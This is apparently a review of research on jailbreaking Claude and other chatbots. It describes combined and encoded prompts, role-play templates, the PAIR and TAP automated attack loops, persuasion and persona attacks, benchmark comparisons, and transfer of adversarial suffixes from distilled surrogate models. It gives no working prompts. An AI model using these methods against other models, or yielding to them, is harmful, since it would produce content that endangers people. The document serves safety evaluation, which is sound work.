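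Claude 2 complied with between 2% and 3% of the plain requests, but only 0.3% of those inside a jailbreak template. The November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a much larger drop, from 33.0% to 2.8%. Apparently the templates had become well known enough to trigger refusals. The *HarmBench* results can't show whether Claude itself had learned to recognise them, because Anthropic's API also applied filters that the researchers could not switch off.

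Chao and colleagues found a similar pattern with ten of the most popular templates from Jailbreak Chat. The average success rate was 0% on Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, 3% on a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and 20% on GPT-3.5. They point out that a well-designed filter could catch these templates, since many mention AIM or DAN by name.

Role-play remains a useful attack in general. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template prompts were among the attacks with the highest average success rates on the systems tested.

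### Combined and encoded prompts

Claude v1.3 did much worse when the attacker used several tricks at once. The strongest prompts in *Jailbroken* combined prefix injection, Base64 and refusal suppression. Refusal suppression gives the model rules against the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. Other attacks hide the request. The distractor attack places it in the middle of an essay about flowers, between two other harmless tasks. Payload splitting breaks the sensitive words into fragments for the model to reassemble.

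| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Combination 1: the three above | 0% | 56% | 66% |
| Combination 2: also sets rules of style | 3% | 69% | 84% |
| Combination 3: also asks for website content | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| Distractors | 25% | 44% | 47% |
| Payload splitting | 9% | 34% | 59% |

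On Claude, the first combination worked on at least four requests that had withstood all three of its tricks separately. Prefix injection alone worked on none of the 32 requests, refusal suppression on 5 and Base64 on 12, so the separate tricks could have broken at most 17 requests between them, while the combination broke 21. *Jailbroken* did not test the combination with one trick removed at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that combined prompts may succeed where single tricks fail because they are further from anything in the safety training.

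The success rates stayed high on the 317 held-out requests. Combination 2 worked on 89% of them with Claude and 86% with GPT-4, and combination 3 worked on 87% with Claude and 93% with GPT-4. The margins of error are three or four percentage points, so neither model was clearly more robust against these two attacks.

GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the encoded prompts, which is the only reason it looks far safer against them. Its replies to the three combinations were almost all unclear, and it also failed to answer a harmless question in the same format. Claude's ability to read Base64 made it more useful to an attacker. In another test, the researchers asked each model to disguise a request in a form it could read back, and Claude sometimes chose Base64 on its own.

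Payload splitting worked on 19 of the 32 requests to Claude but only 11 of the same 32 to GPT-4. With so few requests, part of the gap could be chance. GPT-4 also gave more unclear replies (28%, compared with 16% for Claude), so some of its apparent resistance may have been failure to put the fragments together.

Claude 2 was also vulnerable to combined prompts. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) used a language model to reword the 520 requests in AdvBench and hide them in ordinary tasks, such as completing code or filling in a table. GPT-4 judged the replies.

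| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Sensitive words misspelled | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Request inside a code task | 14.8% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Misspelled and inside a code task | 37.5% | 85.2% | 26.9% |
| Full method | 58.9% | 90.0% | 69.6% |
| Any of six prompts from the full method | 96.0% | 99.8% | 97.9% |

On Claude 2, combining misspelling with the code task gave a success rate about twice the sum of their separate rates. The full method chooses among six kinds of rewording and three kinds of task, and keeps trying until a prompt works on the model under test. In the main experiment, the researchers found working prompts using Claude 2, then sent the same prompts to the other models. The full method's higher success rate on Claude 2 than on GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that Claude 2 was less robust. The important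 comparison is with the suffixes of Zou and colleagues, which got Claude 2 to comply with only 2% of requests from the same dataset.

### Whether training against known attacks is enough

*Jailbroken* concludes that training a model to refuse particular attacks is insufficient, and uses Claude as its example. If Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 against role-play, the training worked very well against AIM but did little to stop the combined prompts.

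How much protection this gave depends on the attacker. Of the 28 attacks the researchers tried on both models, 12 never worked on Claude, while only two never worked on GPT-4. The average success rate was about 17% on Claude and 32% on GPT-4, so a prompt picked at random would have worked about half as often on Claude. That is useful protection if most attackers copy a popular prompt from a website and give up when it fails.

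Claude's better average resistance did not protect it against an attacker who kept trying different attacks. For both Claude and GPT-4, at least one attack worked on each of the 32 main requests. On the held-out requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked on 99% with Claude and 96% with GPT-4. AIM, one of those three, never worked on Claude, so the two combination prompts accounted for the full 99%.

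These numbers show only that Claude's resistance to role-play did not extend to encoded and combined prompts. The researchers could not retrain Claude, so they could not test what would have happened if Anthropic had trained it on those prompts too. They argue that this would still leave gaps, partly because there are so many possible combinations. Ten simple tricks can be combined in 1,013 ways, even if the order doesn't matter, and a developer can't train against each one separately.

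They also argue that making models larger won't solve the problem. Competing objectives come from training, which rewards a model for following instructions and staying close to what it learned from its original text, as well as for safety, and more computing power doesn't remove that conflict. Mismatched generalization may even get worse, because a more capable model can read more kinds of disguised request. GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. The researchers therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect a harmful request written in it. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers had no access to the models' weights or training data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 may differ in more than size.

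Shen and colleagues found that the average success rate of the most common jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 fell from 67% on the June 2023 version to 10% on the November version. Inside prompts that no longer worked, the new version refused even to add 1 and 1, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. To test it, they introduced random typos into the prompts. The success rate of the best prompt rose from 48% to 78% with typos in 5% of the words, and to 86% with typos in 10%. The safeguard apparently depended on the wording of the prompts and did not block the tactic behind them.

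Shen and colleagues did not repeat this on Claude, but *GPTFUZZER* (2023) suggests that Claude 2's resistance to popular templates may have been similarly fragile. The program starts with 77 handwritten jailbreaks and uses a language model to rephrase, shorten, extend and merge them, keeping the versions that work. The researchers developed new templates on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna, then tried the best five on other models with 100 new questions. At least one of the five worked on more than 90% of the questions for Claude 2 and more than 60% for GPT-4.

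The 90% in *GPTFUZZER* is far higher than the 0.3% in *HarmBench*, but the two tests differ. *GPTFUZZER* counts a success if any of five templates works, and it tested Claude 2 through the website for lack of API access. It also judged replies with an automated classifier that, in *HarmBench*'s checks, agreed with human labels only about 75% of the time. With five replies per question, the classifier had five chances to mistake a harmless reply for a jailbreak. The 90% figure is therefore less reliable than the hand-labelled results for Claude v1.3, but it is still a reason to doubt that Claude 2 could resist rewritten templates as well as it resisted the originals.

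## Attacks written by other language models, and a benchmark that compared the chatbots

*GPTFUZZER* varied jailbreaks that people had already written. In October 2023, Chao and colleagues published a method in which one language model writes its own jailbreaks against another and revises them after each refusal. It got GPT-4 to comply with 48 of 100 harmful requests, Claude Instant 1.2 with 3, and Claude 2.1 with none. Most other automated methods also did badly on Claude. The exception was an attack that invents a personality for the model to adopt, which worked more often on Claude 2 than on GPT-4. *HarmBench* ran many attacks on the same requests and found Claude 2 much harder to break than GPT-4, but it did not include the attack that had done best on Claude 2.

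### An attacker that learns from refusals

Chao and colleagues call their method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. It needs only black-box access and uses three models: an attacker, a target and a judge.

1. The attacker receives a harmful request and instructions to find a prompt that makes the target comply.
2. It writes a prompt, and the target replies. The target sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
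3. The judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker gets back its prompt, the reply and the verdict. It writes a short note on what to improve and tries again.

Suppose the target refuses to explain how to cut down a stop sign because this would damage public property. The attacker might use that reason to revise its prompt, moving the scene to a film set where the sign is a prop.

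The researchers ran 30 of these conversations for each request, with up to three attempts in each, so the target received at most 90 prompts. They told the attacker to use role-play in some conversations, logical arguments in others and appeals to authority in others. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model whose developer reported no specific safety measures in its training. GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker, and the researchers suspect that its own safety training was the reason. On average, jailbreaking Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

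| Target | Success rate on 100 requests | Average prompts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The attack failed on all 100 requests to Claude 2.1, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Chao and colleagues also tested PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker. It succeeded on three of the 50 (6%) against each Claude model, compared with 62% against GPT-4.

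Llama Guard, the judge in the main test, probably made all the models look safer than they were. The researchers chose it because it raised few false alarms, but in their check on 100 replies it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed half of the jailbreaks on Claude Instant, that model's true jailbreak rate would be about 6%. The gap with GPT-4 would remain, because Llama Guard would have missed jailbreaks on GPT-4 too.

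Chao and colleagues credit safety training for PAIR's low success rates on Claude and Llama 2, and suggest that an attacker might do better by adapting PAIR's instructions to these models. A low PAIR rate does not prove that a model is robust. On the AdvBench requests, PAIR broke Llama 2 only 10% of the time, but GCG succeeded 54% of the time when it could use Llama 2's own gradients, so PAIR had missed jailbreaks that existed. Outsiders could not run the same check on Claude because they had no access to its gradients.

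In tests on Vicuna, most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and further rounds added little. In very long conversations, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's failure on Claude 2.1 is therefore better evidence that the model could resist many different opening prompts than that it could resist a long, adaptive attack.

Jailbreaks that PAIR had found for GPT-4 rarely worked on Claude. When the researchers sent them unchanged to other models, 71% worked on Vicuna and 65% on GPT-3.5, but only 2% worked on Claude Instant 1.2 and none on Claude 2.1. These prompts are in ordinary, readable English, so they didn't fail because Claude couldn't understand a meaningless string of tokens.

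### Branching and pruning

PAIR follows each line of attack one prompt at a time. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended it into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search that explores several revisions at once.

In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept so far. An evaluator model first removes those that no longer make the original request. For the stop-sign request, it would remove a prompt about repairing a fallen sign. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. If none is a jailbreak, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round. The attacker writes four prompts in the first round, up to 16 in the second and up to 40 in each later one. TAP runs for at most ten rounds.

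The researchers removed each feature in turn to see how much it mattered against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average prompts sent per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without removing off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching raised the success rate more than removing off-topic prompts did. Removing them mainly saved queries, but it also helped the search succeed, because off-topic prompts could otherwise push useful ones out of the ten places.

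Mehrotra and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, but not Claude 1 or Claude 2. TAP succeeded on 60% of the 50 AdvBench requests with Claude 3 Opus, compared with 90% with GPT-4. PAIR succeeded on 24% with Claude 3 Opus and 60% with GPT-4. TAP needed about 116 prompts per request for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 29 for GPT-4.

PAIR succeeded on only three of the same 50 requests when Chao and colleagues tested it on Claude 2, but on 12 when Mehrotra and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Opus. The newer model may have been easier to break with this attack, but the two teams ran their tests separately and got different PAIR success rates even on the same model. For Llama 2, Chao's team reported 10% and Mehrotra's 0%.

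### Persuasion

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeal, expert endorsement, flattery, time pressure and false promises. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any one of them. The result, a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP), reads like a message from someone making a case for their request, and producing it does not require a search for clever instructions.

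PAIR changes a prompt in response to the target's refusal, while PAP mostly switches to another technique. The two overlap somewhat, because PAIR's instructions on logical appeal and authority draw on the work of Zeng and colleagues. In PAIR's tests on Vicuna, though, role-play was much more effective than either, producing 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks.

Over ten trials, PAP succeeded on more than 92% of requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 judged the replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. PAP and the other attacks in the comparison all did poorly on the Claude models. PAIR had failed on both Llama 2 and Claude, but PAP's persuasion worked on Llama 2.

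### The exception: invented personalities

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi et al., 2023) reports the opposite result for Claude 2. The attack starts with a category of harm, such as spreading disinformation, and a specific instruction within it. GPT-4 then invents a personality that would follow the instruction and writes a prompt to get the target model to adopt it. A person can do the same steps by hand, but GPT-4 is much faster.

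| Target | Share of harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% |
| Vicuna | 35.9% |

Without the personalities, GPT-4 gave harmful replies 0.23% of the time. Claude 2 did worse than GPT-4 even though the researchers developed the prompts on GPT-4 and then transferred them to the other two models.

This is surprising because popular role-play templates had almost never worked on Claude. The new personalities may have worked because Claude had learned to recognise characters like AIM and DAN, while a personality invented for a single instruction was unlike anything in its training. But PAIR also writes new role-play prompts, and these failed on Claude 2.1. GPT-4 may have been better at inventing convincing characters than PAIR's attackers, Mixtral and Vicuna.

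The scoring may explain more of the difference. Shah and colleagues used 43 broad categories of harm, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply fell into the relevant category. A reply in which Claude expressed a character's hateful opinions could count as a success even if it contained no information that would help someone do harm. PAIR's requests are more specific, and many are for instructions or a finished piece of writing.

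Vicuna's result is consistent with this. It had the lowest rate here, although PAIR jailbroke it more easily than any other model. Perhaps it was worse at staying in character. If so, Claude 2's 61.0% reflects both how well it role-plays and how readily it says harmful things.

None of these explanations fully accounts for the result. If even a third of the successes on Claude 2 were serious, persona modulation would still have worked far better than PAIR or any popular template. Testing both attacks on the same requests, with the same judge, could show how much better. *HarmBench* was well suited to this comparison, but it left out persona modulation because the attack's procedure did not transfer directly to the benchmark's specific requests.

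### Several attacks on the same requests

The creators of *HarmBench* found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. They built a common one and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. The benchmark has 510 harmful requests, which it calls behaviours. Of these, 110 come with an image, leaving 400 for models that read only text:

- 200 standard requests, similar to those in AdvBench
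- 100 contextual requests, which come with background material, such as a voter's profile and a request for a message that uses it to mislead them about an election
- 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics

The researchers wrote the requests using a summary of the usage policies of four companies, including Anthropic. They wanted more variety than in AdvBench, which has hundreds of requests but, by their count, only 58 distinct ones. They also wanted requests that a search engine could not answer. One researcher spent ten minutes searching online for answers to each of 20 AdvBench requests and found them for half. The same method found no answers for 20 contextual requests.

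The benchmark judges replies with a version of Llama 2 13B that was fine-tuned on cases where its verdicts had differed from GPT-4's. This classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for the GPT-4 judge from PAIR and 70% for the list of refusal phrases that Zou and colleagues had used. It also correctly judged 96% of replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, compared with 51% for Llama Guard. For copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the reply contains passages from the original.

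The table gives success rates in percent on the 400 text requests. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version.

| Prompt or attack | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.0 | 2.0 | 21.0 |
| Prompts by an attacker model, without feedback | 4.8 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| PAIR | 10.0 | 4.8 | 39.3 |
| TAP | 7.0 | 2.0 | 43.0 |
| TAP prompts developed on GPT-4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 54.8 |
| PAP, five techniques | 1.3 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
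| Transferred GCG suffixes | 12.1 | 2.7 | 22.0 |
| Human jailbreaks | 2.4 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

Claude 2 had a lower rate than GPT-4 in every row, usually by a factor of at least eight. Claude 1's rates were in between, though *HarmBench* does not make clear whether it tested the full model or Claude Instant. Claude 2.1 did about as well as Claude 2, with rates of 2.8% for PAIR and 2.5% for TAP.

Against Claude 2, TAP worked no more often than plain requests, and PAP and the human jailbreaks worked less often. TAP's branching and pruning helped a little against GPT-4 but gave no advantage over PAIR on either Claude model. The TAP prompts developed on GPT-4 worked less often than plain requests on both. Wrapping a request in a story or an argument may have made it easier for Claude to detect that something was wrong.

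PAIR's 4.8% success rate on Claude 2 comes from 19 successes, of which four were on standard requests, nine on contextual ones and six on requests for copyrighted text. Claude 2 had already complied with three contextual and five copyright requests when asked directly, so PAIR made little difference on copyright. Of the 200 standard requests, PAIR succeeded on 26 with Claude 1, four with Claude 2 and 77 with GPT-4. These counts are stronger evidence that Claude 2 improved on Claude 1 than the overall rates, which also include the copyright requests.

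GPT-4 complied with 52% of the contextual requests without a jailbreak, compared with 16% for Claude 1 and 3% for Claude 2. Part of Claude's lead in the table therefore comes from refusing more requests that used no jailbreak. Claude 2 also resisted the attack itself better, since PAIR raised its overall compliance rate by less than three percentage points and GPT-4's by about 18.

Small differences between the attacks' success rates on Claude 2 mean little. TAP's 2.0% is eight replies, and a classifier that disagrees with people about 7% of the time could easily have got a few of them wrong. The error rate on Claude's replies was probably lower, since most were refusals and a plain refusal is easy to recognise. The researchers may also have weakened some attacks by replacing the closed models in the original methods with Mixtral to save money, and by using a simpler version of PAP because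 the fine-tuned one was not public. Anthropic's API filters were active, so the rates measure the whole service and not just the model.

### Why the same attack has several success rates

PAIR's results come from several tests, and no two of them agree.

| Test of PAIR | Claude 2 or 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, 100 requests | 0% | 48% |
| Chao and colleagues, 50 AdvBench requests | 6% | 62% |
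| Mehrotra and colleagues, same 50 requests | not tested | 60% |
| *HarmBench*, 400 requests | 4.8% | 39.3% |

In *HarmBench*, Gemini Pro's rate was 35.1%, slightly lower than GPT-4's 39.3%. Chao and colleagues reported 73% for Gemini Pro, and comparing that figure with GPT-4's from *HarmBench* would make Gemini look far easier to break.

One cause is the length of the replies. *HarmBench* found that changing the number of tokens a model could write changed the success rate by up to 30% when replies were judged by searching for set phrases. A longer reply has more room for one of those phrases, and a short reply may stop before the harmful part. Chao and colleagues cut replies off at 150 tokens, as did Mehrotra and colleagues, while *HarmBench* allows 512.

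The number of attempts matters at least as much. PAP's rate of over 92% on GPT-4 is for success within ten trials, while the 16.8% in *HarmBench* is an average over single prompts. If each prompt had an independent 16.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^10, or 84%. The different counting methods could therefore explain most of the gap between the two papers. For Claude 2, the same calculation turns 1.0% into 9.6%. Both estimates are probably too high, since real attempts are not independent.

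Mistakes by the judge can also inflate an attack's measured success rate. PAIR and TAP stop as soon as a judge reports success. If the same judge provides the final score, any false positive during the search counts as a success, and an attack that makes dozens of attempts has dozens of chances to get one. Mehrotra and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 13% for their GPT-4 judge. They also checked replies by hand, and TAP still beat PAIR by 18 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo. *HarmBench* forbids attackers to use its final classifier during the search and supplies a different one instead.

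Comparing models within a single test avoids most of these problems, and Claude 2 resisted PAIR better than GPT-4 in all three tests that included both models. Persona modulation is a real exception to Claude 2's advantage, because the researchers also gave both models the same kind of test there.

### What a successful attack is worth

*HarmBench* counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to carry out the request, even if it does a bad job. Malicious code that does not run still counts. This rule separates a model's safety from its competence, as the researchers intended, but it also means the success rate doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain.

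Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much an attack damages the answers it obtains. Judging the quality of bomb instructions takes an expert, so they used harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They taught models to refuse these questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were still right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

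tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on questions the model did not refuse. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems by up to 91%. TAP also caused large losses, while many-shot jailbreaking caused very little loss. PAIR and TAP may reduce accuracy so much because they rewrite the prompt until the original question is hard to find. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the researchers had told TAP's attacker to keep the core of the question unchanged. Safety training doesn't explain the losses either, because the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy.

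The researchers tested one Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded maths problems to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects, and Claude refused 93% of them, so they did not need to teach it to refuse. To check that the rewording had not made the problems too confusing, they also made versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude could solve in that form.

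Nikolić and colleagues did not test Claude 1 or Claude 2, so it is unknown how much ability these models lost in PAIR's few successes against them. If the loss was as large as on Llama 3.1, many of the 19 successes on Claude 2 in *HarmBench* would have been of little use. The same would be true of PAIR's far more numerous successes on GPT-4, so a large loss would make PAIR less dangerous without changing which model resisted it better. The loss may also depend on the task. Nikolić and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark for AI agents that found little loss of ability after a jailbreak, though it tested only one jailbreak.

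A judge can also mistake a refusal for a success, and it may do so more often with some models than others. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), five small language models worked together to attack GPT-4o and a later Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each target faced 225 attacks on three tasks, and the two targets judged each other's replies. One researcher then read every reply that a judge had counted as a success, looking for concrete steps that someone could use to cause harm.

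| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Replies with usable harmful content | 45.8% | 0.0% |

By this standard, all 90 supposed successes against Claude were false positives. In some replies Claude explained why the prompt was a jailbreak, and in others it reinterpreted the task as something harmless. GPT-4o had often counted a reply as a success because Claude followed the requested format, even though it refused the content.

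The 0.0% depends on one person's reading, and Riegler and colleagues did not record the individual decisions. They also ran three automated graders with a published scoring method that gives some credit for partial compliance. The two that scored every reply rated 5% and 12% of Claude's as harmful, against 44% and 43% of GPT-4o's. The third, an Anthropic model, declined to score 51 of the 450 replies and rated 2% of Claude's remaining replies and 14% of GPT-4o's as harmful. So Claude's true rate may not have been zero, but it was clearly far below 40%.

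This result matters for persona modulation because Shah and colleagues also had a GPT model judge Claude's replies. If GPT-4 counted an attack as a success when Claude 2 stayed in character but withheld the harmful content, the true success rate would be lower than 61.0%. The study by Riegler and colleagues can't show how much lower, because it used a different attack, a later judge and a Claude model released almost two years after Claude 2.

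## Whether suffixes failed because Claude was unlike the models they were built on

An attacker using PAIR or TAP tries out prompts on the target itself. Zou and colleagues instead built their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and then sent them to Claude, so the failures could mean that Claude 2 was robust or only that it was unlike those models. The researchers suspected that this difference made Claude look safer than it was. Later experiments on open models showed that attacks can transfer better when the model they are built on was trained on the target's replies. None of those experiments tested Claude, though, and its difference from Vicuna and Guanaco can't easily explain why one suffix worked on 38% of requests to Claude Instant but only 2% to Claude 2.

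### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning LLaMA, Meta's open model, on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and Zou and colleagues describe Vicuna as, in some sense, a distilled version of GPT-3.5. A suffix that exploits something Vicuna picked up from GPT-3.5 will probably work on GPT-3.5 too.

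The suffixes worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and hardly ever on Claude 2, which made newer models seem more robust. Zou and colleagues warn that this trend may be misleading, because the surrogate gave the suffixes an advantage against GPT-3.5 from the start. They suggest training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4, building suffixes on those, and seeing whether the success rates rise.

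### Why attacks pass between a model and its copy

The explanation comes from work on image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier label a photo of a stop sign as a yield sign by changing the photo too slightly for people to notice.

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it answers "stop sign". An attacker who can't see the target's weights can use a surrogate's weights instead, and change the image in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. For a change of size ε, the target's score then changes by

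−ε × |w| × cos θ

where |w| is the length of the target's list of weights and θ is the angle between the target's weights and the surrogate's. Suppose an image has two pixels and the surrogate's weights are (3, 4). A change of size 1 lowers the surrogate's score by 5. It lowers the score of a target with weights (4, 3) by 4.8, but does nothing to a target with weights (4, −3). Real classifiers are more complicated, but for small changes their gradients play the same role as the weights here.

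Distillation is one way to get a surrogate whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the target's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, using only the labels it returned:

1. They collected a small set of images and asked the target to label them.
2. They trained a surrogate on those labels.
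3. They altered each image in a direction in which the surrogate's answer was changing, and asked the target to label the new images.
4. They retrained the surrogate on the larger set and repeated the process.

The target misclassified 84% of the adversarial images then made on the surrogate. The gradients of surrogates and targets were also correlated. The attack went from the student back to the teacher, which is the direction that matters for Vicuna.

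A high rate like this doesn't show how much the copying helped, because adversarial images often fool unrelated classifiers too. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that this can happen even when the two models have different designs and training data, provided that both learned the same task. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of copying by showing images that fooled a teacher model to students distilled from it and to a student trained independently. In one pairing, the images fooled the independent student 44% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. Images made to fool an unrelated network worked about equally well on both kinds of student, so distillation had passed on the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than just making the students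 easier to fool.

The gain was small, and it disappeared when the teacher and student had very different designs. If language models behaved the same way, an attacker using an unsuitable surrogate would lose some successes, but far from all of them. They may not, because transfer is less reliable outside image classification. Zou and colleagues cite audio models as an example.

### What the 2023 results support

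GPT-3.5 fits the explanation well because it supplied Vicuna's training conversations. The attacks had a higher overall success rate against it, 87%, than against any of the other four commercial models. It was also the exception among the preference-trained models that Meade and colleagues tested.

The results for the suffixes built only on Vicuna fit this explanation less well. The better of the two worked on 34% of requests to GPT-3.5, 35% to GPT-4 and 32% to PaLM 2. If being Vicuna's teacher had been decisive, GPT-3.5's rate should have been much higher than the others. GPT-4 may have resembled GPT-3.5 because OpenAI made both, but Google made PaLM 2, which had no such connection to Vicuna.

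PaLM 2 had eight chances to comply with each prompt, so its overall rate of 66% is weaker evidence than it appears. The rate still makes it unlikely that suffixes work only on a surrogate's teacher. Zou and colleagues suggest that language models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. They cite a theory from research on images that models learn patterns that are useful for prediction but easy for an attacker to disturb. Two models with similar training data would tend to learn the same patterns, even if neither had copied the other.

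Guanaco was LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote both the questions and the answers, so it was not a copy of Claude. Yet the suffix built on Guanaco and Vicuna together worked on 38% of requests to Claude Instant, compared with 3% for the better Vicuna suffix. If the increase came from adding Guanaco and not from luck with a single suffix, the choice of surrogate mattered a great deal, but not because the surrogate was distilled from Claude. Perhaps a suffix that had to work on two families of models relied less on behavior specific to ChatGPT.

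### Suffixes built on imitations of Claude

The December 2023 version of the paper seems to include the missing test. A chart shows the average success rate, across a set of black-box models, of suffixes built on different surrogates. The suffix built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average.

The chart shows an average over several models and gives no separate rate for Claude, so it does not establish that Claude was vulnerable once attackers had a surrogate that resembled it. The invented numbers below show why this matters.

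| Surrogate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Imitation of Claude, first case | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Imitation of Claude, second case | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% | 35% |

In the first case, the better surrogate shows that Claude was vulnerable, as the distillation explanation predicts. In the second, Claude resists the new suffix completely, and the average rises only because the suffix works more often on the other models. That would count against the explanation, since a surrogate trained on Claude's outputs would have worked better on OpenAI's models than one trained on ChatGPT's. The chart is compatible with both cases.

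The paper also doesn't describe how the researchers made the imitations, which version of Claude supplied the outputs, or how much the result would vary with another suffix. Its discussion section still lists the test on distilled copies of Claude as future work. The chart does show that training on Claude's outputs can produce a good surrogate for attacking commercial models in general, but that is weak evidence about Claude's own robustness.

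A clearer test would fine-tune one copy of the same LLaMA model on Claude's replies and another on ChatGPT's. Researchers would build several suffixes on each copy and report the results for Claude and GPT-3.5 separately. If distillation were the main cause, each company's model should be more vulnerable to suffixes built on the copy that was trained on its replies.

### Experiments that trained the surrogate on the target

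Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, came close to this test, but with open models only. They first measured how similarly 20 models represent text. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model, recorded its internal representation of each prompt, and listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is

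(links that appear in both models) / (links that appear in either model)

where a link joins a prompt to one of its 100 neighbours. If one model's three nearest neighbours for a prompt are A, B and C, and another's are B, C and D, two of the four links match. A similarity of 0.5 is high by this measure, and the researchers rarely saw anything above it.

The study then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, took ten replies to each, and checked whether the prompts that worked best on one model also worked best on another. There was always a strong relationship between very similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also had one, so an attack can transfer between models that are not much alike. This part of the study provides little evidence about suffixes in particular, because only two of its 33 kinds of jailbreak used them.

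The second part tested whether making two models more similar causes jailbreaks to transfer better between them. In three pairs of models from different families, the researchers fine-tuned one model (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student, including GCG suffixes built on it, became more successful on the teacher.

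This is good evidence for the mechanism Zou and colleagues proposed. It also shows that the surrogate doesn't have to be trained on the target's answers to harmful requests, so an attacker could in principle have prepared one for Claude by asking only innocent questions. But Angell and colleagues tested only three pairs and one training setup. They also counted the most harmful of ten replies from the target, whereas the 2023 tests on Claude took one reply per prompt.

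### A copy that did not help

Meade and colleagues had already made a distilled copy of a strongly safety-trained model, although they did so to test whether a student would inherit its teacher's robustness. They fine-tuned a plain Llama 2 model on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. The student learned to refuse, and on five sets of harmful requests it gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 0% for its teacher. But GCG broke the student within the first few steps of the search, while the teacher was much harder to break even when the search ran directly on it.

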